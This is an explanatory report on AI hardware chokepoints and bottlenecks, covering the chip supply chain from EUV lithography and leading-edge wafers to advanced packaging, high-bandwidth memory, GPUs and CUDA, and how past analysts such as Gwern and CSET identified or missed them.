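# AI hardware chokepoints: why they were missed and how to forecast the next ones

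## What goes into an AI chip, and what makes a part a chokepoint

An AI hardware chokepoint is an input to AI computing with so few suppliers, and such poor substitutes, that a company or a government can deny it to others. The usual example is the lithography machine that prints the finest patterns on computer chips. Only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, sells it. AI chips are the specialised processors that run AI systems, and companies install them by the hundred thousand in data centres. Making one takes a long chain of factories, machines and materials. Since about 2012 the part of that chain causing most concern has shifted from graphics processors to lithography machines, then to advanced packaging, then to high-bandwidth memory and, in 2026, to the silicon wafers that carry the newest processors and the machines that make them.

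A bottleneck is the input that limits how many AI chips or data centres the industry can finish at a given time. Companies building data centres want to identify bottlenecks because they cause delays. A chokepoint is a part that somebody could cut off, which matters to a government that wants to slow a rival's AI programme or fears the same treatment. A part can be both, but often it isn't. Compute governance, the steering of AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting computing power, depends largely on chokepoints.

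### From design to powered data centre

One example of an AI chip is the B200, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that the American company Nvidia released in 2024. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, so they were used first for computer graphics and later for AI.

Nvidia designs the B200 but doesn't manufacture it. Its engineers turn a list of requirements into a blueprint of the circuit, which takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips, but the research group Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that Nvidia's chips accounted for over 66 per cent of the AI computing power in use by late 2025. Designers use specialised software, and three vendors hold 74 per cent of that market, according to Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a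 study of supplier concentration at each layer of the AI supply chain.

The blueprint goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints it onto wafers, silicon discs 30 centimetres across. This takes hundreds of steps of depositing material, exposing a pattern with light and etching. TSMC then cuts each wafer into dies, which are rectangles of circuitry. A B200 needs two very large dies, of about 800 square millimetres each. TSMC held 75 per cent of all contract chipmaking in the third quarter of 2026, according to *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能 魏哲家直言「台積電一片都不剩」* (何, 2026). Its share is higher in leading-edge logic, meaning processor chips made with the newest processes, which the industry calls 5, 3 and 2 nanometre. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components gives a central estimate of roughly 90 per cent. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs ASML's machines, which use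 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

Three other companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, supply essentially all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. TSMC joins these stacks to the logic dies with very dense wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Virtually all high-end AI chips use TSMC's form of it, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), and Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of the work at 90 per cent.

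After a chip is packaged, manufacturers mount it on a circuit board and build the boards into servers and racks. No firm in this business has a position like TSMC's or ASML's. The data centre operator then has to supply everything around the chips, which Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists as network switches, host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery and the building itself. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so a site with 100,000 of them needs 100 megawatts before cooling. Three companies hold 63 per cent of the cloud market, but many generators supply the electricity.

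Every step has its own suppliers. Some chips need up to 500 specialty chemicals, according to the OECD, and a disruption to any one input can affect the finished product.

### Why a chokepoint need not be a bottleneck

Dependence on a supplier creates a chokepoint only when substitutes are hard to find. The United States imports most of its coffee and bananas, but Wilse-Samson points out in *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure* that this gives foreign governments little leverage, because other sellers and other foods are easy to find. Chokepoints also differ by country. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed Chinese articles on import dependence and found that the most acute chokepoints for China are technologies dominated by one or a few companies in the United States and like-minded democracies.

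None of this has anything to do with whether the part is scarce. Imagine a sole supplier with a half-empty factory. It can refuse to sell to a given customer, and that customer has nowhere else to go, but no other buyer has to wait. Packaging moved some way in this direction during 2025. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 99 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the first quarter and about 84 per cent in the last, on Epoch AI's estimates. The shortage eased, and TSMC's dominance stayed where it was. (The other 16 per cent was not all idle, since it includes chip designers that Epoch AI does not track.)

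A part with several makers can also run short. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* lists five makers of ordinary DRAM, including the Chinese firm CXMT, which had 10 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026. DRAM still ran short, and its price rose steeply. Revenue in the third quarter was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped grew by only about 4 per cent, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reported in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

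DRAM is an imperfect example because three of the five makers hold 87 per cent of sales. Electricity is a clearer one. No single company controls the power supply to American data centres, yet a typical new generator waits about five years for a grid connection. Akimitsu gives power no concentration score because the constraint comes from physics and permits, not market shares.

### The scarcest part sets the total

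An AI chip needs every one of its parts, so the number of finished chips depends on whichever part runs out first:

*output = the minimum, over all parts, of (total capacity × share available to AI ÷ amount used per chip)*

The number of chips that can be made is the smallest number that any one part's supply would allow. Here is an invented industry with three parts.

| Part | Total capacity | Share available to AI | Amount used per chip | Chips this part allows |
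|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 50 wafers | 10% | 1/20 of a wafer | 100 |
| Packaging | 4 wafers | 100% | 1/15 of a wafer | 60 |
| Memory | 800 stacks | 80% | 8 stacks | 80 |

This industry finishes 60 chips, and the spare logic and memory sit in a warehouse. If the packaging firm doubles its capacity to 120 chips, output rises only to 80, because memory is now the limit. Doubling packaging capacity therefore raises output by a third, and adding more packaging after that doesn't raise it at all. TSMC plans its packaging with the same constraint in mind. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026), Chiam, Xie and Wang, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that the company has no reason to build more packaging lines than its wafer supply can feed.

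The bottleneck can also move when a chip's design changes, even if no factory opens or closes. If the next chip in the example needs 12 memory stacks instead of 8, there is only enough memory for 53 chips. Memory per chip has also grown in real designs, from 141 gigabytes of HBM in Nvidia's H200 to 288 in its later B300.

The amount used per chip has to include waste. A die that fails testing still uses wafer area, and when packaging fails, the manufacturer loses the dies and the memory already attached. If one package in five fails, making 100 working chips takes enough memory for 125. Epoch AI includes these losses in its estimates of what each designer consumes.

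The formula leaves out stockpiles, which can carry a buyer through a shortage for a while. Chinese companies, for example, bought large amounts of HBM in late 2024, before American export controls on it took effect. The formula also treats the chip's design as fixed, although a designer with enough notice can use less memory or another form of packaging. It therefore describes a quarter or a year better than a decade. Parts beyond the three in the formula can also run short. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the chip company Broadcom named optical components and printed circuit boards among its limits. A shortage of either can hold back finished products even when chips are plentiful.

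### Lead time, headroom and concentration

Lead time, the time from deciding to add capacity to getting output from it, is much longer than the time it takes to make a chip. Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks between a finished logic wafer and the sale of the chip that contains it, but a new factory takes years. TSMC must build a cleanroom, a dust-free hall, before it can install machines, and Chiam and colleagues expected in March 2026 that the company would fall short of demand for two years. Counterpoint Research forecasts, as reported by 凤凰网, that most of the big new memory plants won't start production until 2028.

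A long lead time is a problem only for buyers who start late. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in remarks quoted by the newsletter Stratechery that cloud companies had told him they began work on their power supply five or six years earlier, and that their bottleneck was now TSMC's silicon. Wei was repeating what customers said about their own planning, so his remarks don't show that power was plentiful everywhere.

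Until new capacity arrives, AI companies can still get more of a part by outbidding buyers who use it for something else. Headroom is the share of a part's supply that they could win this way. In 2025 the four big American chip designers took about a tenth of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, while phones, PCs and networking equipment used much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) therefore treats logic as a softer constraint in that period than packaging or HBM, which go almost entirely into AI chips and so have few other buyers to outbid.

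Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving 5 per cent of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI would make about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, and moving 25 per cent would make about 700,000, if there were enough memory and packaging for them. They also estimate that this headroom will shrink, with AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output rising from just under 60 per cent in 2026 to 86 per cent in 2027. Those percentages cover a single process and include host processors and networking chips, so they can't be used to extend Epoch AI's series. But they show how quickly a part with plenty of headroom can lose it, which makes headroom a natural basis for a forecasting test.

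Concentration, unlike headroom, helps show who could withhold a part. The common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A single supplier gives an HHI of 10,000, and ten equal suppliers give 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. Akimitsu scores EUV lithography at 10,000, advanced packaging at 8,100 and cloud computing at 1,410.

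The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shows that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, does not measure scarcity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of the market, Samsung 33 and Micron 18, in rounded figures from Counterpoint Research. Those shares give an HHI of about 3,900, equivalent to a market of two and a half equal firms. A year earlier, the shares were 64, 15 and 21 per cent, and the HHI was about 4,800. HBM supply therefore became less concentrated over a year in which the memory makers sold out and buyers found it harder to get.

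The index can also mislead about control. Samsung and SK Hynix are both South Korean, so grouping the same shares by each firm's home country raises the index to about 7,200. That number is more relevant to anyone worried about what a government might do. The index can also be high for products that are easily replaced. In data from around 2021 that Lin discusses in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Japan had 88 per cent of the market for the robots that move wafers around a factory, but these are fairly simple machines and five other economies make them. Japanese firms' 96 per cent share of the market for tools that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals is more serious, because advanced lithography requires those tools and the makers elsewhere sell less advanced ones. The index can help identify possible chokepoints, but somebody still has to work out how long replacing each one would take.

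### Cheap parts can stop production

A part's cost is a poor guide to the harm its absence would do. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks the production cost into $2,900 for HBM, $1,100 for packaging, less than 15 per cent for the logic dies, and the remainder for other components and losses. Nvidia's margin on the chip is about 80 per cent, which implies a price near $32,000, so packaging is between 3 and 4 per cent of what the customer pays. But a B200 is unusable without packaging, so Nvidia can't sell the chip if that step is unavailable.

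Akimitsu explains the general point by separating price from quantity. When an input's price rises slightly, the cost of the product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If the share is 0.1 per cent, a 10 per cent price rise adds 0.01 per cent to the cost, which no buyer of AI chips would notice. If the input is unavailable, output falls to zero whatever the share, because the limiting-input formula doesn't include price.

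Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary supply. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The example is weaker for AI processors, because they consist mainly of silicon. Gallium compounds matter more in power electronics and optical links, so a cut-off would probably affect data centres through those parts, and stocks would delay the effect.

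### The order of the bottlenecks so far

The table below starts in 2024 because Epoch AI's component figures start then. Packaging was already short before that, and data-centre power has also delayed projects since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The periods overlap because one part can stay scarce after another has become scarcer. Some of the evidence for 2026 comes from TSMC. In June, Wei said that demand had exceeded what the company could supply (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). In December, he told customers that no spare wafers were left. Shilov reports in *'Remember his face'* (2026) that TSMC traced the problem to a shortage of chipmaking tools.

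| Period | Bottleneck | Sign of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Advanced packaging | Four US designers used 98 to 99% of CoWoS capacity | Epoch AI |
| 2025, worst in the second half | HBM | The same four used 97% of supply in the last quarter | Epoch AI |
| From early 2026 | Leading-edge wafers, with memory still short | 3-nanometre lines full, AI taking just under 60% of output | Chiam and colleagues |
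| December 2026 | Chipmaking machines, which hold back new wafer capacity | TSMC attributes its lack of spare wafers to too few tools | Shilov |

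## Lithography up to 2022: one supplier, and the analysts who noticed

Policy analysts singled out ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines seven years before a shortage of chipmaking machines began to hold back AI. They were thinking about export controls rather than a shortage, because any government that could stop ASML's exports could decide which countries made the most advanced chips.

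### How an EUV machine prints a chip

Lithography determines where a chip's transistors and wires go. A machine uses light to project the pattern on a plate, called a mask, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. A developer solution then washes away part of the coating, and etching tools cut the pattern into the layer below. Chipmakers repeat this for dozens of layers.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

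*narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in. The factor *k* depends on how well the chipmaker has tuned the process, and in a single exposure it can't go below 0.25. The best machines before EUV, called argon fluoride (ArF) immersion scanners, use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35, thanks to a film of water between the lens and the wafer. If *k* is 0.3, they print lines about 43 nanometres wide. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an aperture of 0.33 and the same *k*, the lines are 12 nanometres wide. (Process names such as "5 nanometre" no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip.)

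ASML's machine makes EUV light from tin because no lamp gives enough light at the required wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The machine releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber, each roughly 25 micrometres across. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse then turns it into plasma at around 200,000 degrees, which gives off the light. A curved mirror gathers the light and sends it on, while a flow of hydrogen keeps tin from building up on the mirror.

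Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors where older ones used lenses. An ordinary mirror would also absorb the light. The German company Carl Zeiss coats its EUV mirrors with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, so that the faint reflections from all the layers add up. Each mirror still reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. After ten reflections less than 3 per cent is left, which is why the source has to be so powerful.

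The mask is also a mirror, with light-absorbing material covering part of it. A narrow band of light sweeps across the mask, and further mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions during the sweep, the mask four times as fast. The stages that carry them must stay synchronised to within about a nanometre, because each layer has to line up with the layers beneath it. One sweep covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Each die in Nvidia's B200 is close to that limit, so Nvidia had to join two dies to make the chip much bigger.

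### Why nobody else makes one

An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts, weighs 180 tonnes, travels in 40 freight containers and costs about $123 million, according to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a CSET study by Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021). The main obstacle for a competitor is finding or creating equivalents of ASML's suppliers, which spent many years developing the hardest parts for this one machine. Zeiss makes the mirrors, and another German firm, Trumpf, makes the laser amplifiers. The light source comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013.

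Much of what these companies know isn't written down. CSET's Saif Khan consulted experts on China's chip industry in 2019 and concluded that missing know-how held it back more than a lack of money, blueprints or machines to take apart. According to the same study, which Khan wrote with Mann and Peterson, ASML itself took a decade after selling its first EUV tool to make the technology good enough for mass production. A working prototype in another country would therefore be weak evidence that a second supplier was close.

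### How ASML became the only seller

EUV started as research in several countries. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT projected early images with roughly this kind of light in the mid-1980s, and American laboratories took up the idea. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers set up a company called EUV LLC, which paid three US national laboratories about $250 million to develop a prototype. The consortium needed a manufacturer to turn the prototype into a product, but the United States no longer had a strong lithography company. American officials let ASML take part, on conditions, and kept out Nikon because they saw Japan as the main competitor in chips. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, an American lithography firm with rights to the consortium's results.

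Nikon and Canon kept developing EUV in Japan, and Nikon built a prototype in the late 2000s. But both were losing sales of ordinary lithography machines to ASML, so they had less to spend on a machine that no factory could use yet, and they eventually gave up. By 2020 neither was trying to develop EUV, Khan and colleagues report, and ASML had more than 85 per cent of the market for scanners and steppers, the lithography machines used for mass production.

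ASML had trouble paying for EUV too, so in 2012 it turned to its biggest customers. Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought 23 per cent of the company for about €4 billion and promised another €1.5 billion for research. Some of the research money was for machines that could handle 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry later abandoned. The three investors were rival chipmakers, but they probably had little choice but to support the same supplier, because by then no other company was likely to deliver EUV machines.

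The machine was very late. When the consortium showed its prototype in 2001, its members expected production to start in 2005. Intel announced in 2004 that it would use EUV in 2009. In 2010 ASML was taking orders for production machines to be delivered in 2012, so chip production could have begun that year or the next. Samsung and TSMC reached volume production with EUV around 2019.

| Forecast made | By | Expected production | Expected wait | Actual wait, to 2019 |
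|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | EUV LLC's members | 2005 | 4 years | 18 years |
| 2004 | Intel | 2009 | 5 years | 15 years |
| 2010 | ASML | 2012 or 2013 | 2 to 3 years | 9 years |

Each time, the real wait was at least three times as long as the forecast. Three cases are too few for a rule, but much of the later delay had one cause that outsiders could follow. The machines that ASML shipped from 2010 initially had light sources of roughly 10 watts, and volume production eventually needed about 250. A dim source means a long exposure for every wafer, so a chipmaker could print excellent patterns and still make too few chips to cover the cost of the machine. The wattage would have been a better guide than the announcements to when volume production would start.

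The delay did little damage to chip supply. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, plots fifty years of data and finds that the number of transistors per unit area doubled about every two and a half years throughout, even though EUV machines were "many years late". Chipmakers instead used the older immersion machines to print one layer in several exposures, each adding lines between the previous ones. This took more steps and cost more, but it worked down to the 7-nanometre processes. Nvidia's A100, its main AI chip from 2020, came from a TSMC process that didn't use EUV. Its successor, the H100 of 2022, did need EUV. Nvidia's leading AI chips therefore didn't depend on EUV for most of the period in which analysts were describing it as a chokepoint.

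### Gwern's essay of 2012

*Slowing Moore’s Law*, a 2012 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, looked for a weak point in the chip industry before the analysts at CSET did. It has since been updated with later figures. Gwern was interested in whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. This would take an enormous amount of computing power, so a government could delay it by slowing the improvement of chips. Gwern credits the computer scientist Anthony Berglas with an earlier version of the idea, a ban on building faster processors.

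Gwern treated the industry as a network and looked for the point that everything passes through, which was the chip factory. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at 130 nanometres, but only five could at 22 or 20. The cost of a leading factory had risen from $1.5 billion in 1998 to more than $9 billion for a TSMC plant in 2012. Gwern expected the economies of scale behind this to keep concentrating production, and they did. By 2020 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel had significant capacity for processors at 10 nanometres or below. Gwern also warned that a war between China and Taiwan would interrupt chip deliveries to the rest of the world.

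Gwern discusses lithography only as an expense, with machines at $40 million each in 2009. The main text never mentions ASML, and EUV appears just once, in a consultant's list of difficulties expected after the 14-nanometre generation. Gwern had found the concentration among factories but didn't trace the supply chain back to the company that equipped them.

Gwern collected past accidents to show how fragile the chip industry was. In one, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan in July 1993 stopped most of the world's production of a resin used in packaging DRAM chips. Within four weeks the average spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte. The analyst Jim Handy, whom Gwern quotes, says the industry found plenty of alternative resins within a week, so on his account the plant was a poor chokepoint. He attributes the size of the price rise to a DRAM shortage that had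 begun before the explosion and lasted until the end of 1995 for other reasons.

Gwern also tried to forecast hard-drive prices after floods in 2011 knocked out factories in Thailand, which had a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing. Gwern assumed that prices would go back to halving every year, which meant a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33. Gwern suspected that this was partly because mergers had left fewer drive makers competing on price. The essay doesn't mention HBM, which the memory industry standardised only in 2013.

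### CSET's search for China's chokepoints

At CSET, Khan (2019) asked more specifically, in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, which inputs the United States and its allies could use to keep China from making advanced AI chips itself. Khan divided the industry into eight sectors and compared the market shares of companies and countries. Equipment stood out because six companies had 78 per cent of the market. Lithography was the most complex and concentrated part of that sector.

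Khan named lithography as China's primary chokepoint, followed by the tools that deposit and etch thin films and inspect the result. The brief covers older immersion machines as well as EUV because only ASML and Nikon sold immersion machines, and factories used them for everything between 45 and 7 nanometres. Without either kind, Khan estimated, Chinese factories would eventually be limited to 90-nanometre chips at best, while leading AI chips needed 16 nanometres or less. The brief mentions packaging only in its list of sectors and doesn't mention HBM. The following year, in CSET's *AI Chips*, Khan and Mann explained why AI needs specialised processors and left the details of the supply chain for later.

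Khan and colleagues supplied those details in January 2021. They split the chain into dozens of segments, from design software to wafer-marking machines, and collected 2019 market shares, mostly by the country where each company had its headquarters. They rated China's ability in each segment on a four-step scale from high to minimal or none, and defined a chokepoint as a necessary item that only the United States and its allies produced and in which China rated low or worse. They considered a chokepoint more robust if the item was physical and hard to steal, was expensive, depended on unwritten know-how and came from a few suppliers protected from newcomers by economies of scale.

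EUV machines ranked first by every one of these standards. Immersion scanners were next, and the list also included inspection tools, light-sensitive chemicals, masks, design software and leading-edge factories. The study is more useful than a ranking by concentration would have been, because it allows for exceptions. For example, only American companies sold the machines that mark wafers with an identifying number, but others could easily learn to make them.

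In a companion paper, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), Khan worked out what governments could do with the list. One calculation shows that controlling a tool with only one supplier doesn't necessarily give the most leverage. If allied governments withheld only the tools for 5-nanometre chips, which in practice meant EUV, China could still make or buy older chips that cost less than twice as much for the same computing. Cutting China off at 16 nanometres would make that computing cost five times as much, and cutting it off at 28 nanometres, where immersion machines become essential, would make it cost thirteen times as much. Khan therefore treated a ban on EUV alone as a fallback. The Netherlands had already stopped licensing EUV sales to China in 2019, and Khan wanted it and Japan to restrict immersion machines too, even though these had two suppliers. Khan also advised the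 United States and Germany to control the light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers in ASML's machine.

Several of these judgements held up. Khan expected that China would need at least ten years to develop a commercial EUV machine, and none had appeared by 2022. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main lithography company, planned to introduce an immersion scanner for 28-nanometre chips in 2021 or 2022. Khan and colleagues doubted that it would be ready for mass production so soon, and it wasn't. Khan also named gallium and rare earths as materials China might withhold in return, two years before China began requiring licences for gallium exports. Khan rated the gallium risk as only moderate, partly because producers outside China had spare capacity.

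### Packaging and memory in the same tables

Khan and colleagues perceptively observed that packaging was becoming a bottleneck on chip performance, because the wiring between processor and memory was getting denser much more slowly than the chips themselves. HBM and CoWoS exist to solve this problem. But Khan and colleagues didn't ask how many packages the industry could make.

Their description of supply was close to the opposite of what buyers found a few years later. They described assembly, testing and packaging as labour-intensive work with the lowest barriers to entry in the industry. China was strong in it, with 22 per cent of the world's plants, so they saw packaging as a possible weakness for the United States, not a chokepoint for China. In a table, they listed TSMC among the companies that package chips in-house, alongside Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

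The category was too broad because it combined the routine work of wiring up a cheap chip and sealing it in plastic with the very dense wiring that joins an AI processor to its memory. Market shares by country in this category range from 29 per cent for Taiwan and 28 for the United States down to 5 for Europe, which gives an HHI of roughly 2,100, against Akimitsu's 8,100 for advanced packaging alone. The figures are from different years, and the first groups companies by country while the second counts them individually, but grouping can only raise an HHI. Most of the gap comes from where each author drew the category's boundary. Akimitsu advises drawing it where substitution becomes hard, and an ordinary packaging plant can't substitute for CoWoS. TSMC had offered CoWoS since the early 2010s, and Nvidia was using it for its data-centre GPUs by 2016, so a narrower category was possible in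 2021.

The same thing happened with memory. Khan and colleagues thought that memory was easier to make than processors and that producers competed mostly on price, at which Chinese firms excel. They concluded that memory design was "unlikely to remain a major chokepoint for China". This was a reasonable forecast for ordinary DRAM. The Chinese company they had in mind, ChangXin (CXMT), grew from less than 1 per cent of the market in 2019 to 10 per cent by 2026. The forecast was not reasonable for HBM, which they didn't treat separately. In the part of the study on chip design, the term appears only once, in the title of a news article about a Chinese graphics card cited in an endnote.

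### The industry's study and the White House review

Two broader studies followed in 2021, when a shortage of mostly older and simpler chips had stopped production at car factories. In April the Semiconductor Industry Association (the American trade body) and Boston Consulting Group published a study comparing regions by their share of each activity in the supply chain. They counted more than 50 points at which a single region had over 65 per cent of the world market, and they found 92 per cent of the capacity for processors below 10 nanometres in Taiwan. They estimated that electronics companies would lose almost $500 billion in revenue if Taiwan's contract chipmakers stopped work for a year. They also identified packaging as an activity concentrated in Taiwan and mainland China, but HBM wasn't among their main findings.

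President Biden had ordered the White House review in February 2021, and it covered advanced packaging from the beginning. The Commerce Department's March notice asking the public for evidence included the term in its title, as the heading of the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Risks in the Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging Supply Chain* (2021) shows. The finished review, published in June, examined how far the United States relied on other countries for design, manufacturing, packaging, materials and equipment. It repeated the point about ASML and EUV. It also warned that the country depended heavily on Asia for packaging and that Chinese investment in advanced packaging could upset the market.

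The review came closer than CSET's tables to identifying packaging as the part that would be short in 2023, but its concerns were where the packaging plants were and China gaining ground. A reader could have concluded that the United States should build packaging plants at home, but not that TSMC would soon have too little capacity for Nvidia. HBM wasn't a main finding here either.

### Who could cut off a part, and when it would run out

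The CSET studies answered their own question well. They identified the company that could withhold the most advanced machines, the governments with power over that company, and the parts of the machines that a competitor would struggle to obtain. None of the studies from 2012 to 2021 gave a date by which AI demand would exhaust the supply of any of these inputs, or a method for finding one.

Part of the reason is that the analysts mostly worried about too much capacity. Khan wrote that the world market could support only a handful of the most advanced factories, so a subsidised plant in China would take the place of one in Taiwan or the United States. On this view, demand limits production, and governments compete to serve it. The assumption was sensible in 2021, since AI still made up a small share of chip demand. Sales of all discrete GPUs, including those for games, came to $11.9 billion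 in 2019, about 3 per cent of the $412 billion chip market.

Forecasting a shortage requires figures for total capacity, use per chip and growth in the number of chips. Khan and colleagues had total capacity for wafers, from the industry body SEMI, and converted it into national percentages. Their one direct sign of scarcity is in an endnote, which says that ASML was struggling to build EUV machines fast enough and that its backlog of orders was approaching two years. They use this to show how complex the machine is. It also showed that chipmakers couldn't quickly buy more machines if demand jumped, though the orders at that point came mainly from makers of phone and computer processors.

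Evidence of growth was also available. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, calculated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. That was a reason to ask what would happen if AI stopped being a small customer for chips, although it didn't measure total chip demand, since a few record-breaking projects can grow quickly while the rest of the market doesn't. Khan and colleagues cite the OpenAI analysis once, to support the claim that GPUs had become the most widely used chips for training AI.

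## GPUs up to 2023: how AI came to depend on them

GPUs became the standard chips for AI because neural networks mostly do the kind of arithmetic that GPUs were built to do for video games. Nvidia then made its GPUs easier to program than its rivals' chips, and researchers built their software around Nvidia's. By the end of 2022, AI depended heavily on this one chip designer. Nvidia still had more chips than it could sell at that point, but its best chip was sold out six months later.

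### Why neural networks suit GPUs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. To get one number in the new list, the computer multiplies every number in the old list by its own weight and adds up the products:

*output = weight₁ × input₁ + weight₂ × input₂ + … + weightₙ × inputₙ*

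A simple function then adjusts the result. Computing the sums for the whole list is a matrix multiplication. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 17 million multiplications for each example, but the 4,096 sums are independent, so a chip can work on all of them at once. Training usually handles examples in batches, and with 512 examples in a batch, this layer has 2.1 million independent sums.

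A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every computer, has a few fast cores designed for varied instructions. A GPU has thousands of simpler units that perform the same operation on different numbers. Games need this because moving a scene on the screen means multiplying the coordinates of many points by small matrices. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this mathematics "strikingly similar" to that of image-recognition networks. It reports that Nvidia's A100 has up to 6,912 of these units and performs more than 300 trillion operations a second at low precision.

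AI researchers also got GPUs cheaply. Engineers had tried to build special hardware for neural networks since at least 1990, but the market for it was tiny. Gamers bought GPUs in huge numbers, and competition for their money brought prices down, according to the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). The survey also reports that GPUs sped up training by a factor of 50 or more.

### CUDA and the cost of leaving

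Early GPUs could only draw pictures, so a researcher who wanted to train a neural network on one had to write the calculation as graphics operations. A few groups did this in 2005, with modest gains. In 2007 Nvidia released the first version of CUDA, a programming language similar to C that let people write ordinary calculations for its GPUs. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) reports that by 2009 one group had image-recognition networks running about a hundred times faster on GPUs than on CPUs.

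AlexNet persuaded most of the field to use GPUs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. They had trained it for five or six days on two GTX 580s, gaming cards that had gone on sale at $499 each. The software library *MatConvNet* (2014) could train AlexNet at 264 images a second on a single GPU, more than ten times as fast as on CPUs. At that speed, AlexNet's 90 passes through 1.2 million images take under five days. At a tenth of the speed, researchers would wait almost seven weeks to find out whether an idea works.

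Nvidia released a library of ready-made routines for neural networks in 2014. Its paper, *cuDNN* (2014), notes that most entries in that year's ImageNet contest used GPUs. The routines made one tool, MatConvNet, about 40 per cent faster than its basic GPU version, and the developers of other popular tools adopted them too. Most AI researchers therefore never wrote CUDA themselves, but worked in a more convenient language with tools that called Nvidia's routines. The same program might run slowly on a rival's chip, or not at all, until somebody had written and tuned equivalent routines.

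This cost is mostly fixed, so it deters small buyers much more than large ones. If moving to a rival's chip cost $6 million in engineering and saved $3,000 per chip, only buyers of more than 2,000 chips would save money. Large training runs published from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs, according to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), so hardly any research group had a reason to leave Nvidia.

The choice of chip also influenced which ideas researchers pursued. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best one. The transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017, consists largely of big matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which designs that run well on GPUs attract more tests, tools and money, but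 concedes that this doesn't prove the alternatives were better. The loop tied AI to chips that are good at matrix multiplication. Several companies can design such chips, but AI came to depend on Nvidia's in particular because of the software.

### Data-centre GPUs and Google's TPU

Nvidia began to design GPUs for data centres, and they grew less like gaming cards. The P100 of 2016 was its first GPU with HBM, and the V100 of 2017 added circuits used only for multiplying small matrices. Nvidia still earned more from games than from data centres until the financial year that ended in January 2023.

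Google was big enough to build its own alternative to GPUs. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a chip that Google had been running in its data centres since 2015. The tensor processing unit (TPU) had 65,536 small multipliers arranged in a grid, and it ran Google's trained networks 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and CPUs of its day. The first version couldn't train networks, but the second, from 2017, could.

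The project started with a forecast of demand in 2013, when Google's engineers calculated that if people spoke to its voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need twice as many data centres. They were counting inference, which means running a finished model for its users, whereas most public forecasts of AI computing over the next decade counted training.

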